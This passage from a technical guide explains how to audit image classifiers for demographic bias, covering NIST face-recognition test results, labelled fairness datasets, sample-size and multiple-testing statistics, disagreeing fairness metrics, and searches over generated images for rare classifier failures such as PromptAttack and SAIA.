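Error rates still differ widely between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which each algorithm searches for 654,431 people in a database of about 350,000. NIST has no reliable record of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. The eight groups are women and men from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST's examples include a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women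 as for Eastern European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer can avoid most of the disparity by choosing the algorithm carefully.

These ratios partly reflect who is in the database, because a person has more chances of a false match when more people from their group are on file. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches come only from a person's own group, the 200-fold gap falls to about 60-fold per woman on file, and the 19-fold gap rises to about 50-fold. NIST warns that its false positive rates do not apply to other databases, though they are useful for comparing algorithms on this one.

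A second NIST test compares pairs of photographs, which avoids the problem of database size. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people match by mistake. It then measures the false match rate for each of 50 groups, formed from five regions, five age bands and two sexes. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings of the leading algorithms had changed by September 2026, but the disparities had persisted.

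Measuring the two kinds of error separately also helps to find their causes. NIST attributes many false negatives to poor photographs, such as pictures of very tall people taken with the camera at the wrong height, or underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, which better lighting can fix. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm can give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. Having too few training images of that group can cause this.

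NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from one photograph, a task much closer to image classification than face matching is. These estimates also have errors that vary with region and sex. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 one company, Innovatrics, brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. The lowest false positive rate in one of the age-check tests was 0.017 ± 0.010.

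### Datasets that come with group labels

Few teams can photograph hundreds of politicians or get access to a government's visa archive, so many start with a public dataset. Researchers have used four in particular. Kärkkäinen and Joo released FairFace in 2019, with faces taken mostly from Flickr. Meta published two versions of Casual Conversations, which contains videos of paid participants, in 2021 and 2023. In 2023 it also published FACET, which has photographs of people in 52 categories such as "nurse" and "guitarist". Sony AI released FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, in November 2025.

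| Dataset | People | Source of the group labels | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 faces, roughly balanced across seven race categories | Crowd workers, judging by appearance | No label |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 paid volunteers in seven countries | Volunteers for age, gender and disability; annotators for skin tone | Fitzpatrick and Monk scales |
| FACET | About 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs | Trained annotators, judging by appearance | Monk scale |
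| FHIBE | 1,981 paid volunteers from 81 countries and areas, in 10,318 photographs | Volunteers themselves | Six categories |

FHIBE differs from most earlier collections in its consent rules. Sony paid the volunteers, told them how researchers would use the photographs, and lets them withdraw at any time. The dataset's terms allow researchers to use the images to test for bias but not to train ordinary models. Because volunteers can withdraw, a later team may not be able to get the same images, so auditors need to record which version of the dataset they used.

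Sony's researchers used FHIBE to test models for several tasks, including face detection and face matching. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers traced part of the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in this group. They could do so only because FHIBE records hairstyle. When asked a neutral question about a person's occupation, vision-language models sometimes gave stereotyped answers, describing people from particular ancestry and pronoun groups as thieves, drug dealers or sex workers.

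The source of the group labels affects what a gap means. Volunteers know their own age and ancestry better than a stranger does, so FHIBE's self-reported labels are better for testing whether a product works for people of a given ancestry. Labels based on appearance, as in FACET, are easier to collect for many photographs and suit questions about how a classifier treats people who look a certain way. But annotators disagree, and their mistakes shrink the measured gap, as described earlier.

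Skin tone is difficult to record under either approach. The Fitzpatrick scale has only six types and was designed to predict sunburn. The Monk scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and represents darker skin better. With both scales, annotators judge the shade from a photograph, and lighting can change how it looks. Both scales also run only from light to dark, although skin varies in hue as well. A gap in error rates between skin tones doesn't prove that skin tone caused it. Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors including cultural norms* quotes a review of face recognition research that found no consensus that skin tone is the main driver of differences between groups.

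A more basic limitation is that these datasets lack the labels most builders need. FACET could be used to test a classifier that recognises nurses and guitarists, and FairFace one that estimates age, but neither could be used to test a classifier for moles or explicit images. A team can still use FHIBE to measure a content filter's false positives, but not its false negatives. For anything else, the team has to collect and label its own images.

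### How many images a group needs

A confidence interval gives a range of true error rates that fit the test result. With a 95% interval, the method captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for small groups. If *p* is the observed error rate, *n* the number of images and *z* is 1.96, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

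With 4 errors in 40 images, the observed error rate is 10% and the confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. That is too wide to show whether the classifier does well on this group or is wrong almost a quarter of the time. With 40 errors in 400 images, the interval narrows to between 7% and 13%. With no errors in 40 images, the interval still extends to almost 9%. The simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width in that case, wrongly implying that the classifier never fails.

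The largest gaps in *Gender Shades* easily pass this check. Microsoft's classifier misclassified about 56 of 271 darker-skinned women, which gives an interval of 16% to 26% for the error rate. It made no mistakes on about 385 lighter-skinned men, so the interval for that group has an upper limit of 1%.

When the gap is smaller, the auditor should calculate an interval for the difference itself, because the two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 400 images of group A and 36 on 400 images of group B. The separate intervals, 3.3% to 7.6% and 6.6% to 12.2%, overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points, which excludes zero.

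It is also important to decide how many images to collect before testing. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size that matters. For a test at the 5% level, the number of images needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Detecting an error rate of 10% in one group against 5% in another requires 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 images per group. Detecting 6% against 5% requires about 8,200 per group. If the error is a missed disease, these must all be images of sick patients. When a tenth of patients are sick, finding 430 such images means testing about 4,300 patients per group.

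Measuring errors on combined groups takes many more images. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 combinations, so 430 images of each would total 25,800. FHIBE's 1,981 volunteers would average 33 people per combination, and some combinations would have far fewer.

Repeated images of the same person add less information than images of different people. FHIBE has about five photographs of each volunteer, and a classifier that fails on one photograph of someone will often fail on the next. The effective number of images is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per person and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person. If ρ is 0.5, FHIBE's 10,318 photographs give about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. An auditor can allow for this by resampling people instead of photographs when calculating the confidence interval.

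With small samples, teams also commonly make the opposite mistake of treating a gap that is not statistically significant as proof of equal treatment. With 5 errors in 100 images of one group and 8 in 100 of another, the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 points, which is compatible with both no gap and a serious one. It is safer to release the classifier only if the upper end of the interval falls below the limit the team has set, because a team that collects too few images then fails the audit instead of passing it by default.

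### Testing many groups at once

If an auditor tests one group at the 5% level and there is no real gap, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. With 40 groups, no real gaps and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the auditor should expect two on average. In practice the tests aren't independent, because the same photograph can count towards both "women" and "over 65", so the 87% figure will differ. Testing many groups still raises the risk of a false alarm, which gives a builder who dislikes a result an easy excuse to dismiss it as chance.

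The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a gap counts as significant only if one at least as large would occur by chance less than 0.125% of the time. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. With 430 images per group, the probability of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 5% falls from 80% to about 34%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 910 images per group.

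The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The auditor lists the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which rises down the list. For 40 tests and a tolerance of 10%, the limits are 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and so on. The auditor finds the last *p*-value below its limit and flags that group and every group before it in the list. On average, up to a tenth of the flagged groups will be false alarms. This is often reasonable for an audit before release, since a false alarm only creates extra checking for the team, while a missed gap reaches the public.

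Other remedies reduce the number of tests or make better use of the images:

- The team can name a few groups in advance as the ones that decide the release and treat the rest as exploratory. A serious gap among the exploratory groups then needs a second test before it counts.
- It can search one half of the images for gaps and test only the suspicious groups on the other half. Each interval is then about 40% wider than it would have been with all the images.
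- It can merge small groups, as *Gender Shades* merged six skin types into two. Any difference between the merged groups disappears.
- It can use a statistical model that pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. This steadies the noisy estimates, but it also flatters a small group on which the classifier really is bad.
- It can collect more images of the small groups, which avoids all of these compromises but is usually the most expensive option. Generated images are cheaper, though results on them may not hold for real photographs.

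The most useful precaution requires no extra testing: reporting how many groups the team tested, including those without a gap, so that readers can judge how surprising the worst result is.

### When fairness metrics disagree

A table of 50 error rates is hard to use when choosing between two models, so auditors often condense it into one number. Which model looks fairer can depend on the number they choose. In this invented example, the first four rows give the false positive rates of two models on four groups, and the last four rows condense those rates in different ways, with lower values being fairer.

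| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Group B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Group C | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Group D | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Highest minus lowest | 2.0 points | 0.95 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 3 | 20 |
| Highest divided by geometric mean | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the sum of |*x_i* − *x_j*| over all ordered pairs of groups, divided by 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the average rate, where *n* is the number of groups. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of the rates. Model 2 is fairer by the first two measures and less fair by the other two. Yet three groups do better under Model 2 than under Model 1, and none does worse. The ratios are higher for Model 2 because it is exceptionally good for group A. Choosing Model 1 for its lower ratio would give groups C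 and D three times as many false positives as they would have under Model 2.

Ratios are also unreliable when errors are rare. If the true false positive rate for group A is 0.05%, a test on 2,000 images will produce one false positive on average. Finding two instead would halve the ratio, and finding none would make it impossible to calculate.

This kind of disagreement occurs in practice. In *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, the testing company Fime describes a study in which it and academic partners compared 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Different metrics led to different conclusions, and the best choice depended on the type of bias. Sanon (2026) concludes in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. This is a problem for anyone who wants a certificate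 with one pass mark, because a supplier could choose the metric on which its product does best.

ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, the international standard for reporting such differences in face recognition and other biometric systems, does not resolve which summary measure to use. NIST describes two as mandatory under the standard, the Gini coefficient and the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, but these are two of the measures that disagree in the table. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard calls for differences and ratios by group but does not prescribe one overall metric. The best protection is to publish the full table of rates, so that readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer.

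A classifier can have equal error rates in two groups and still give less reliable positive results in one of them. Suppose it detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If 10% of the first group is sick, half of its flagged patients have the disease. If 30% of the second group is sick, 79% of its flagged patients do. A doctor should therefore trust a positive result less in the first group, which someone could reasonably call unfair. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg and colleagues, proved in the mid-2010s that an imperfect classifier generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive results when the condition is more common in one group. The team has to decide which matters more for the classifier's intended use. For a screening test, where the main danger is a missed case, comparing false negative rates is usually the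 better choice.

### Software for the calculations

Two open-source tools do most of this arithmetic. Fairlearn, a community project that began at Microsoft, has a component called MetricFrame. It takes the correct answers, the classifier's outputs and one or more columns of group labels, and returns any chosen metric for each group and combination of groups. It needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs, so it works with classifiers from PyTorch, Keras or Hugging Face. It can also estimate confidence intervals by resampling the images, but not by default.

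Google's Fairness Indicators shows error rates by group at several thresholds side by side, making it easy to see a gap that widens as the threshold falls. It builds on TensorFlow's model analysis library, so it mainly suits teams that already use TensorFlow. Neither tool corrects for the number of groups tested or detects when several photographs show the same person, so the auditor has to do both.

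### Gaps that no label covers

Even with enough images and a sensible metric, this method can find gaps only between labelled groups. FairFace has no skin-tone labels, so an auditor who relies on it has to add them before calculating error rates by skin tone. Sony's researchers could connect errors to hairstyle because someone had recorded it. In the heart study, the widest gap was in a subgroup that was not identified in the medical records.

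Adding labels helps, but each new attribute takes annotators' time and at least doubles the number of groups to compare. The auditor also has to think of the attribute first. A classifier that fails on people photographed from below can pass an audit that compares errors by age, sex and skin type, however many images the auditor collects.

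## Searching generated images for the classifier's failures

An auditor who has no photographs of a subgroup can generate some with a text-to-image model. Few teams have pictures of small orange minivans in snowy forests, for example, but the model can produce hundreds. Testing another subgroup then takes so little effort that a program can test thousands and list the ones on which the classifier does worst.

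### The search loop

Most of these searches repeat five steps:

1. Choose settings for a few attributes, such as an orange minivan in snow.
2. Have the generator make one or more images with those settings.
3. Run the classifier on the images.
4. Score the result, for example by whether the label was wrong.
5. Use the scores so far to choose the next settings.

An auditor who asks the generator for a minivan already knows the correct label, provided the generator drew one, so nobody has to label the images. The search also needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a commercial service whose weights and training data are secret.

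The choice of settings matters because failures can be rare. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of images wrong in one of 1,000 subgroups and almost none wrong elsewhere. Images drawn at random from all the subgroups would contain about one such error in 3,300, and the auditor could learn little about the cause from a single error. Searching near the settings that produced a failure gives the auditor more information from the same number of images. However, the results no longer give a meaningful overall error rate, because the search selects many images for being likely to make the classifier fail.

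### Bayesian optimisation over generated faces

*Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (McDuff, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2019) used this loop to test commercial face-analysis services. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network to produce faces from 100 random numbers and a specified race and gender. The training images came from a large collection of celebrity photographs. They used nationality as a rough substitute for race, looking up people's nationalities in online biographies and keeping those from countries with fairly uniform populations. They took 5,000 images for each of four regional groups (Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White), half of men and half of women. These 20,000 images showed only 1,367 people, and everyone in the White group was Australian.

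The search looks for settings that maximise

L = (1 − α) × L_c + α × min_i ‖Θ_i − θ‖.

Here θ is the setting to test, and L_c is 1 if the classifier misclassifies the resulting image and 0 otherwise. The last term is the distance from θ to the nearest Θ_i, where each Θ_i is the setting of a failure already found. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of variety in the score. With α at 0.6, a repeat of a known failure scores 0.4. A correctly classified image at a distance of 1 from every known failure scores 0.6, and a new failure at that distance scores 1.

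Calculating L for a setting requires generating an image and querying the classifier, so the search uses a Gaussian process to predict L at untested settings. This statistical model estimates the value at an untested setting from the values at similar tested settings, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. McDuff and colleagues used a standard version, which assumes that the values at two settings θ and θ′ have a correlation of exp(−‖θ − θ′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

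Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to decide what to test next. It picks the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the result would beat the best one so far, counting any worse result as zero. If the model predicts μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the best result so far is L*, the expected improvement is

(μ − L*) × Φ(*u*) + σ × φ(*u*), with *u* = (μ − L*)/σ,

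where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best result so far is 0.50. A setting with a prediction of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.054. One with a prediction of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30 has an expected improvement of 0.076. The search therefore tries the setting with the lower prediction, because it knows much less about it.

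### Results for IBM and SightEngine

McDuff and colleagues tested IBM's and SightEngine's face-detection and gender-classification services on 400 images per trial. The table shows the error rates as percentages.

| Service and task | All | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, face detection | 8.05 | 16.9 | 7.63 | 3.96 | 3.80 | 11.3 | 2.27 |
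| IBM, gender | 8.26 | 9.00 | 2.13 | 20.0 | 1.87 | 15.8 | 0.27 |
| SightEngine, face detection | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| SightEngine, gender | 2.84 | 3.39 | 0.74 | 5.85 | 1.38 | 5.14 | 0.00 |

IBM's service missed Black faces more than four times as often as White ones and got the gender of one in five Northeast Asian faces wrong. McDuff and colleagues conclude that both IBM's and SightEngine's services failed at significantly higher rates on African and South Asian faces, but SightEngine's face detector missed no Black or South Asian faces. It missed only Northeast Asian faces, at a rate of 0.13%, which could mean just one or two images. SightEngine's gender classifier also made fewer errors on South Asian faces than on any other group.

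The figures in the "All" column depend partly on which images the search sampled. IBM's face-detection rates for men and women average to 8.05% only if about 64% of the images showed men. The rates for individual groups are less sensitive to this, though they still depend on the generator. Almost all the gender errors were men classified as women, whereas *Gender Shades* had found that IBM's classifier performed worst on darker-skinned women. IBM had updated its product between the two studies, but the generator may also have produced some men with few of the features that the classifier relies on. McDuff and colleagues suggest that a fringe, make-up or a lack of facial hair may explain some of the errors.

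On IBM's service, Bayesian optimisation found almost 50% more failures than random sampling did with the same number of images. It found the most failures with α set to 0.6. But the caption of the graph comparing the two methods gives α as 1, which under the formula would ignore the classifier's errors, so it is unclear which setting produced the gain.

That gain is modest for such a small search space. Four regions and two genders make only eight combinations, and an auditor could test 50 images of each. By the figures in the table, someone who generated only men would find roughly 80% more failures on IBM's service than someone who generated equal numbers of men and women. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019), made a similar point, calling the procedure "most likely an overkill" for eight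 possible values. If the search could choose only among those eight, the distance term would also stop helping once every combination had produced a failure, because every setting would then be at distance zero from a known failure.

The same reviewer asked why the researchers had not searched the real training photographs instead. In the final version of the paper, they compared the two searches and found gender-classification failures at a 16% higher rate with generated images. This was partly because the search ran out of real photographs in the regions where the classifier failed, while the generator could keep making more images.

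The method becomes more useful with more attributes, because the number of combinations soon exceeds what anyone can test one by one. Testing only race and gender also misses many possible causes of failure. *CIFA* examines how lighting, image quality, pose, background and partly hidden faces interact with demographic attributes, but McDuff and colleagues' generator has no setting for any of these.

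### Searching over written descriptions

A text-to-image model lets the auditor vary many more attributes, since almost any word in the prompt can specify one. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) introduces a search called PromptAttack that uses this flexibility. The auditor first lists attributes and a few possible values for each. This list is called the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system has to work. Each combination of values is a subgroup, and a template turns it into a prompt. The template for minivans was "[viewpoint] view of [size] [colour] minivan in front of [weather] [background]".

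With 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, there are 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups. These counts include a neutral option for every attribute except viewpoint. Testing every subgroup with 16 images each would take 299,520 images.

PromptAttack reduces this number with combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering. The method relies on the observation that many faults require only two or three particular settings, so a tester can cover every small combination of settings without covering every large one. For example, if a car can be red or blue, the weather sunny or snowy, and the background a forest or a city, there are eight full combinations, but four tests include every possible pair of values: red, sunny, forest; red, snowy, city; blue, sunny, city; and blue, snowy, forest.

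For the minivans, Metzen and colleagues covered every combination of three values with 1,230 subgroups, or 19,680 images. This is close to the minimum, because the colours, weather and backgrounds alone make 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations. But the search can miss a failure that needs four particular values, because 1,230 subgroups can include at most 26% of the 4,680 combinations of size, colour, weather and background.

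PromptAttack scores each subgroup by the median loss over its 16 images, where the loss on image *x* is 1 − *f*(minivan | *x*) and *f*(minivan | *x*) is the classifier's score for the correct label. The median limits the effect of bad images. If 5 of the 16 images contain no minivan and have a loss of 1, while the other 11 have a loss of 0.05, the mean is 0.35 but the median is still 0.05. But the median can also miss real failures that affect fewer than half of a subgroup's images. To look for a particular mistake, PromptAttack instead uses the classifier's score for the wrong label, such as "snowplow".

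Bayesian optimisation uses early results to choose later tests, whereas PromptAttack fixes its list of tests in advance. A fixed list wastes images on subgroups where the classifier does well, but it lets the auditor reuse one set of images to check any number of classifiers for any number of mistakes. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its method describes images with text attributes, as PromptAttack does, but uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which combinations to generate next, because generating images for every combination takes a lot of computation.

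### A minivan mistaken for a snowplow

Metzen and colleagues tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet. The table shows how one of them, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, labelled generated images of minivans seen from behind.

| Words added to the prompt | Labelled "minivan" | Labelled "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Small | 100% | 0% |
| Orange | 100% | 0% |
| Snowy | 97% | 3% |
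| Forest | 100% | 0% |
| Small, orange, snowy and forest | 70% | 30% |

No single change caused more than 3% of errors, but all four together made the classifier label 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow". An audit that varied one attribute at a time would have missed this. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that a view from behind hides the plow.

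The images probably did not cause these errors. On 400 images from the same prompt, an older network, VGG16, labelled 25% "snowplow", but the newer ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% that way, so most of the images evidently contained enough information to identify a minivan. The classifiers also did poorly on different subgroups. When the prompt specified a front view in sunny weather with people in the background, ViT-L/32 labelled 24% of the minivans "pickup" and ResNet-50 labelled 15% that way.

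The larger samples also guard against false alarms, which are likely when a search ranks 1,230 subgroups using only 16 images of each. Generating hundreds of new images of a suspect subgroup is much cheaper than photographing more minivans.

### Images of people

The Google Photos case led Metzen and colleagues to search for the same kind of mistake. They took two networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet and compared only their scores for "homo", the category for humans, and "ape". This comparison treats each network as a hypothetical two-label classifier, since the full network could have given one of thousands of other labels a higher score. The operational design domain covered age, gender, region of origin, hair and background. It contained 12,150 subgroups, and they tested 1,371 of them.

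Both networks classified most subgroups correctly. But for old African men with long hair, the smaller network, Mixer-B/16, gave "ape" the higher score in 25% of 1,000 images, compared with 3% for the larger network. In Metzen and colleagues' rankings, the smaller network's ten worst subgroups were all old people, and seven were African. Eight of the larger network's ten worst were Arab women, so a test designed around one network's failures could easily have missed the other's.

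The researchers warn that their generated images of old African men with long hair looked rather alike. The failure therefore probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes, and the 25% is not an estimate for real people who fit the description.

### Can the search recover a planted error?

A search that finds some of a real classifier's errors may miss many more, and nobody has a full list to check it against. To test PromptAttack against known answers, Metzen and colleagues built classifiers with planted errors. They started with CLIP, which can tell cars from trucks by comparing each image with the phrases "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". They added phrases for a chosen colour, background and type of car, and made the classifier lean towards "truck" only when an image matched all of them. One such classifier might fail on red vans in forests and work normally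 on other cars.

The researchers planted 20 such errors, one at a time, in a domain of 100 subgroups, and checked how highly PromptAttack ranked the right subgroup. With at least 16 images per subgroup, its ranking was close to perfect. Image quality mattered less than whether the images matched the prompt. Cutting the diffusion process to five steps made the images visibly worse, but the search still worked. Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to two later versions made the search less accurate, because the car's colour often spread into the background of their images.

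These results don't cover errors outside the list, because every planted error was in one of the 100 subgroups. Searching 100 subgroups is also easier than finding a rare combination among 18,720.

### Starting from the classifier's own mistakes

An auditor can use the classifier's mistakes to decide what to test instead of writing a list. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) of DeepMind started with a plain prompt, such as a realistic photograph of a fly. They collected the generated images that the classifier got wrong, grouped similar ones and had a captioning model describe each group. Each caption became a hypothesis about the cause. To test it, they generated new images from the caption and checked whether the classifier failed on them more often than on images from the plain prompt. They then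 removed parts of the caption to find which words mattered.

The table shows three failures of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Subject and added description | All errors, plain prompt | All errors, with description | Specific mistake | Rate, plain prompt | Rate, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |
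| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |

The net made "chain-link fence" more than 3,700 times as likely, though the absolute rate was still under 2%. A team deciding whether to release a classifier should give more weight to the absolute rate, since a mistake can be rare even when the ratio is huge.

The researchers kept generating images until each specific mistake had occurred 20 times, which took about 15.4 million images for the three examples, including 9.1 million for the plain prompt for the cat. An auditor who counts errors of any kind needs far fewer images. At an error rate of 0.48%, about 4,200 images of flies contain 20 errors.

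The two approaches test different images, because open-ended search sees little of the subgroups that its generator seldom draws unprompted. When Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures of cars from a plain prompt, at least one of their 100 subgroups made up less than 0.01% of the images. When they named the colour, background and type of car in the prompt, every subgroup made up at least 0.5%, where an even split would be 1%. In an example from Wiles and colleagues, the search found that green backgrounds caused errors on Persian cats, but the researchers later found that cats walking in snow had an error rate of 8.15%, more than twelve times the rate for green backgrounds.

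They also started from captions of photographs already known to fool classifiers and built a set of 12,332 generated images that ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained with a different random seed, failed on 78% of them. Most of the failures were therefore not specific to one training run, but a team that retrains its classifier should still repeat the search.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

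Newer searches rely more on language models. *DILLEMA* (2025) converts a real image into a written description. A language model then identifies what could change, and a diffusion model generates the altered scene while keeping the original layout.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets a language model run the whole investigation. The system, SAIA, proposes an attribute that the classifier might rely on, such as a classroom in pictures of teachers, and tests the idea by generating and editing images. When it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes prompts for images that should get high scores and images that should get low ones if the conclusion is right. FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator than those Metzen and colleagues used, then produces the images. If the classifier's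 scores don't separate the two sets well enough, SAIA starts again with the new evidence. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies. Its conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier systems that did not recheck their answers. In widely used models, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

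SAIA had more trouble with combinations of attributes. The researchers built five models that needed two attributes together, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. In five models where either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped once it had a satisfactory explanation. This is a serious weakness in an audit because a team that corrects the first bias may assume the classifier is fixed. SAIA also did less well when the planted bias ran against stereotype, as with a classifier that detects aprons only when men wear them. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations narrow the ideas it tries.

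Other recent work applies the loop to different kinds of model. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion XL to search for road scenes that make object detectors fail, and 6.58% of its generated images caused a failure. Its similarity comparison used 76 images, and 5 out of 76 is 6.58%, so the sample was probably small. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a questioner that asks a vision-language model increasingly difficult questions. It works with an existing dataset, so it avoids an image generator's mistakes but can't test scenes that the dataset lacks.

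*VLTest* (2026) changes both the picture and the question given to a vision-language model, and looks for cases where the model answers correctly after either change alone but fails when both are made. It found 91 to 197 such failures per 1,000 attempts. In most of the failures it could analyse, the effects of the two changes added up, each reducing the model's margin for error, and only 16.5% needed an interaction between picture and text. The minivan result may have a similar explanation. Four changes that each slightly lower the correct label's score can together produce a wrong label, even if none does so alone.

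### What these searches cannot reach

A search that starts from a list can only test what is on the list. PromptAttack varied the minivan's colour, size and surroundings but not the time of day or the camera's focus, so it would miss a failure on blurred photographs taken at dusk. Open-ended search and SAIA don't use a written list, but they are limited by what the generator tends to produce, what the captioning model describes or what the language model outputs.

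Some properties are also hard to put into words. Metzen and colleagues give the geometric layout of a scene as an example, and Wiles and colleagues found a picture of a crayfish that the classifier called a chain-link fence. A person could see why at once, but the caption described the animal's colour, antennae and position, which was not enough to recreate the picture.

Searching a generator's latent codes requires no words. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) looks for whole regions of latent codes whose images the classifier mistakes for a chosen wrong class. In each of nine experimental settings, it found a larger share of the failures than the comparison methods, which included Bayesian optimisation, but it also raised more false alarms. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared two ways of choosing latent codes on three sets of small images.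 Mixing codes, with a search for the point where the classifier's answer changes, found failures at a higher rate than shrinking random codes towards the average, and produced more varied and more valid images.

Searching latent codes gives the auditor a collection of images that the classifier mislabels, but no description of what they share. The auditor needs that description to decide whether the failure is a bias, who it affects and which real photographs to collect. A latent search is also limited to images its generator can produce, and generators trained on small images of clothing or animals cover much less than a text-to-image model does.

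Text-to-image models often do poorly on the rare subgroups that auditors most need to test. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested current generators on 113 unusual pairs of concepts and on matched common pairs. The generators did well on the common pairs and consistently worse on the unusual ones. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that even the leading generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, often drew the wrong number of objects, garbled text and distorted shapes. These generators are therefore poor tools for testing whether a classifier fails on road signs or on photographs of exactly four people.

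When a generator draws a subgroup badly, the search may report a false failure because the picture doesn't match the prompt, or miss a real one because the generator replaced an unusual scene with a familiar one. In Metzen and colleagues' minivan images, "lightning" usually produced a well-lit scene, and many pictures that should have had people in the background had none. *FailureAtlas* (2025) applies a similar search to generators, combining objects and attributes layer by layer to map what they draw wrongly. An auditor could use such a map to remove unreliable combinations before testing a classifier, and collect real photographs for those subgroups instead.

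## Changing one attribute at a time

The most direct way to test whether an attribute affects a classifier is to change only that attribute in an image. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, introduces the idea with a well-known hiring experiment. University staff assessed résumés for a laboratory manager job that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was either John or Jennifer. They favoured John, and only the name could explain the preference. For an image classifier, the equivalent of the second résumé is a counterfactual image, a copy edited to change only one attribute.

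Comparing error rates across groups of real photographs shows which people the errors affect, but not what causes them. If a smile detector does worse on older people, the cause might be their wrinkles, but their photographs may also have been taken in dimmer light, in other poses or with older cameras. An auditor can match photographs on a few of these things but never on all of them. Editing a photograph so that only one attribute changes can show whether that attribute causes the errors.

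### A test of a smile detector

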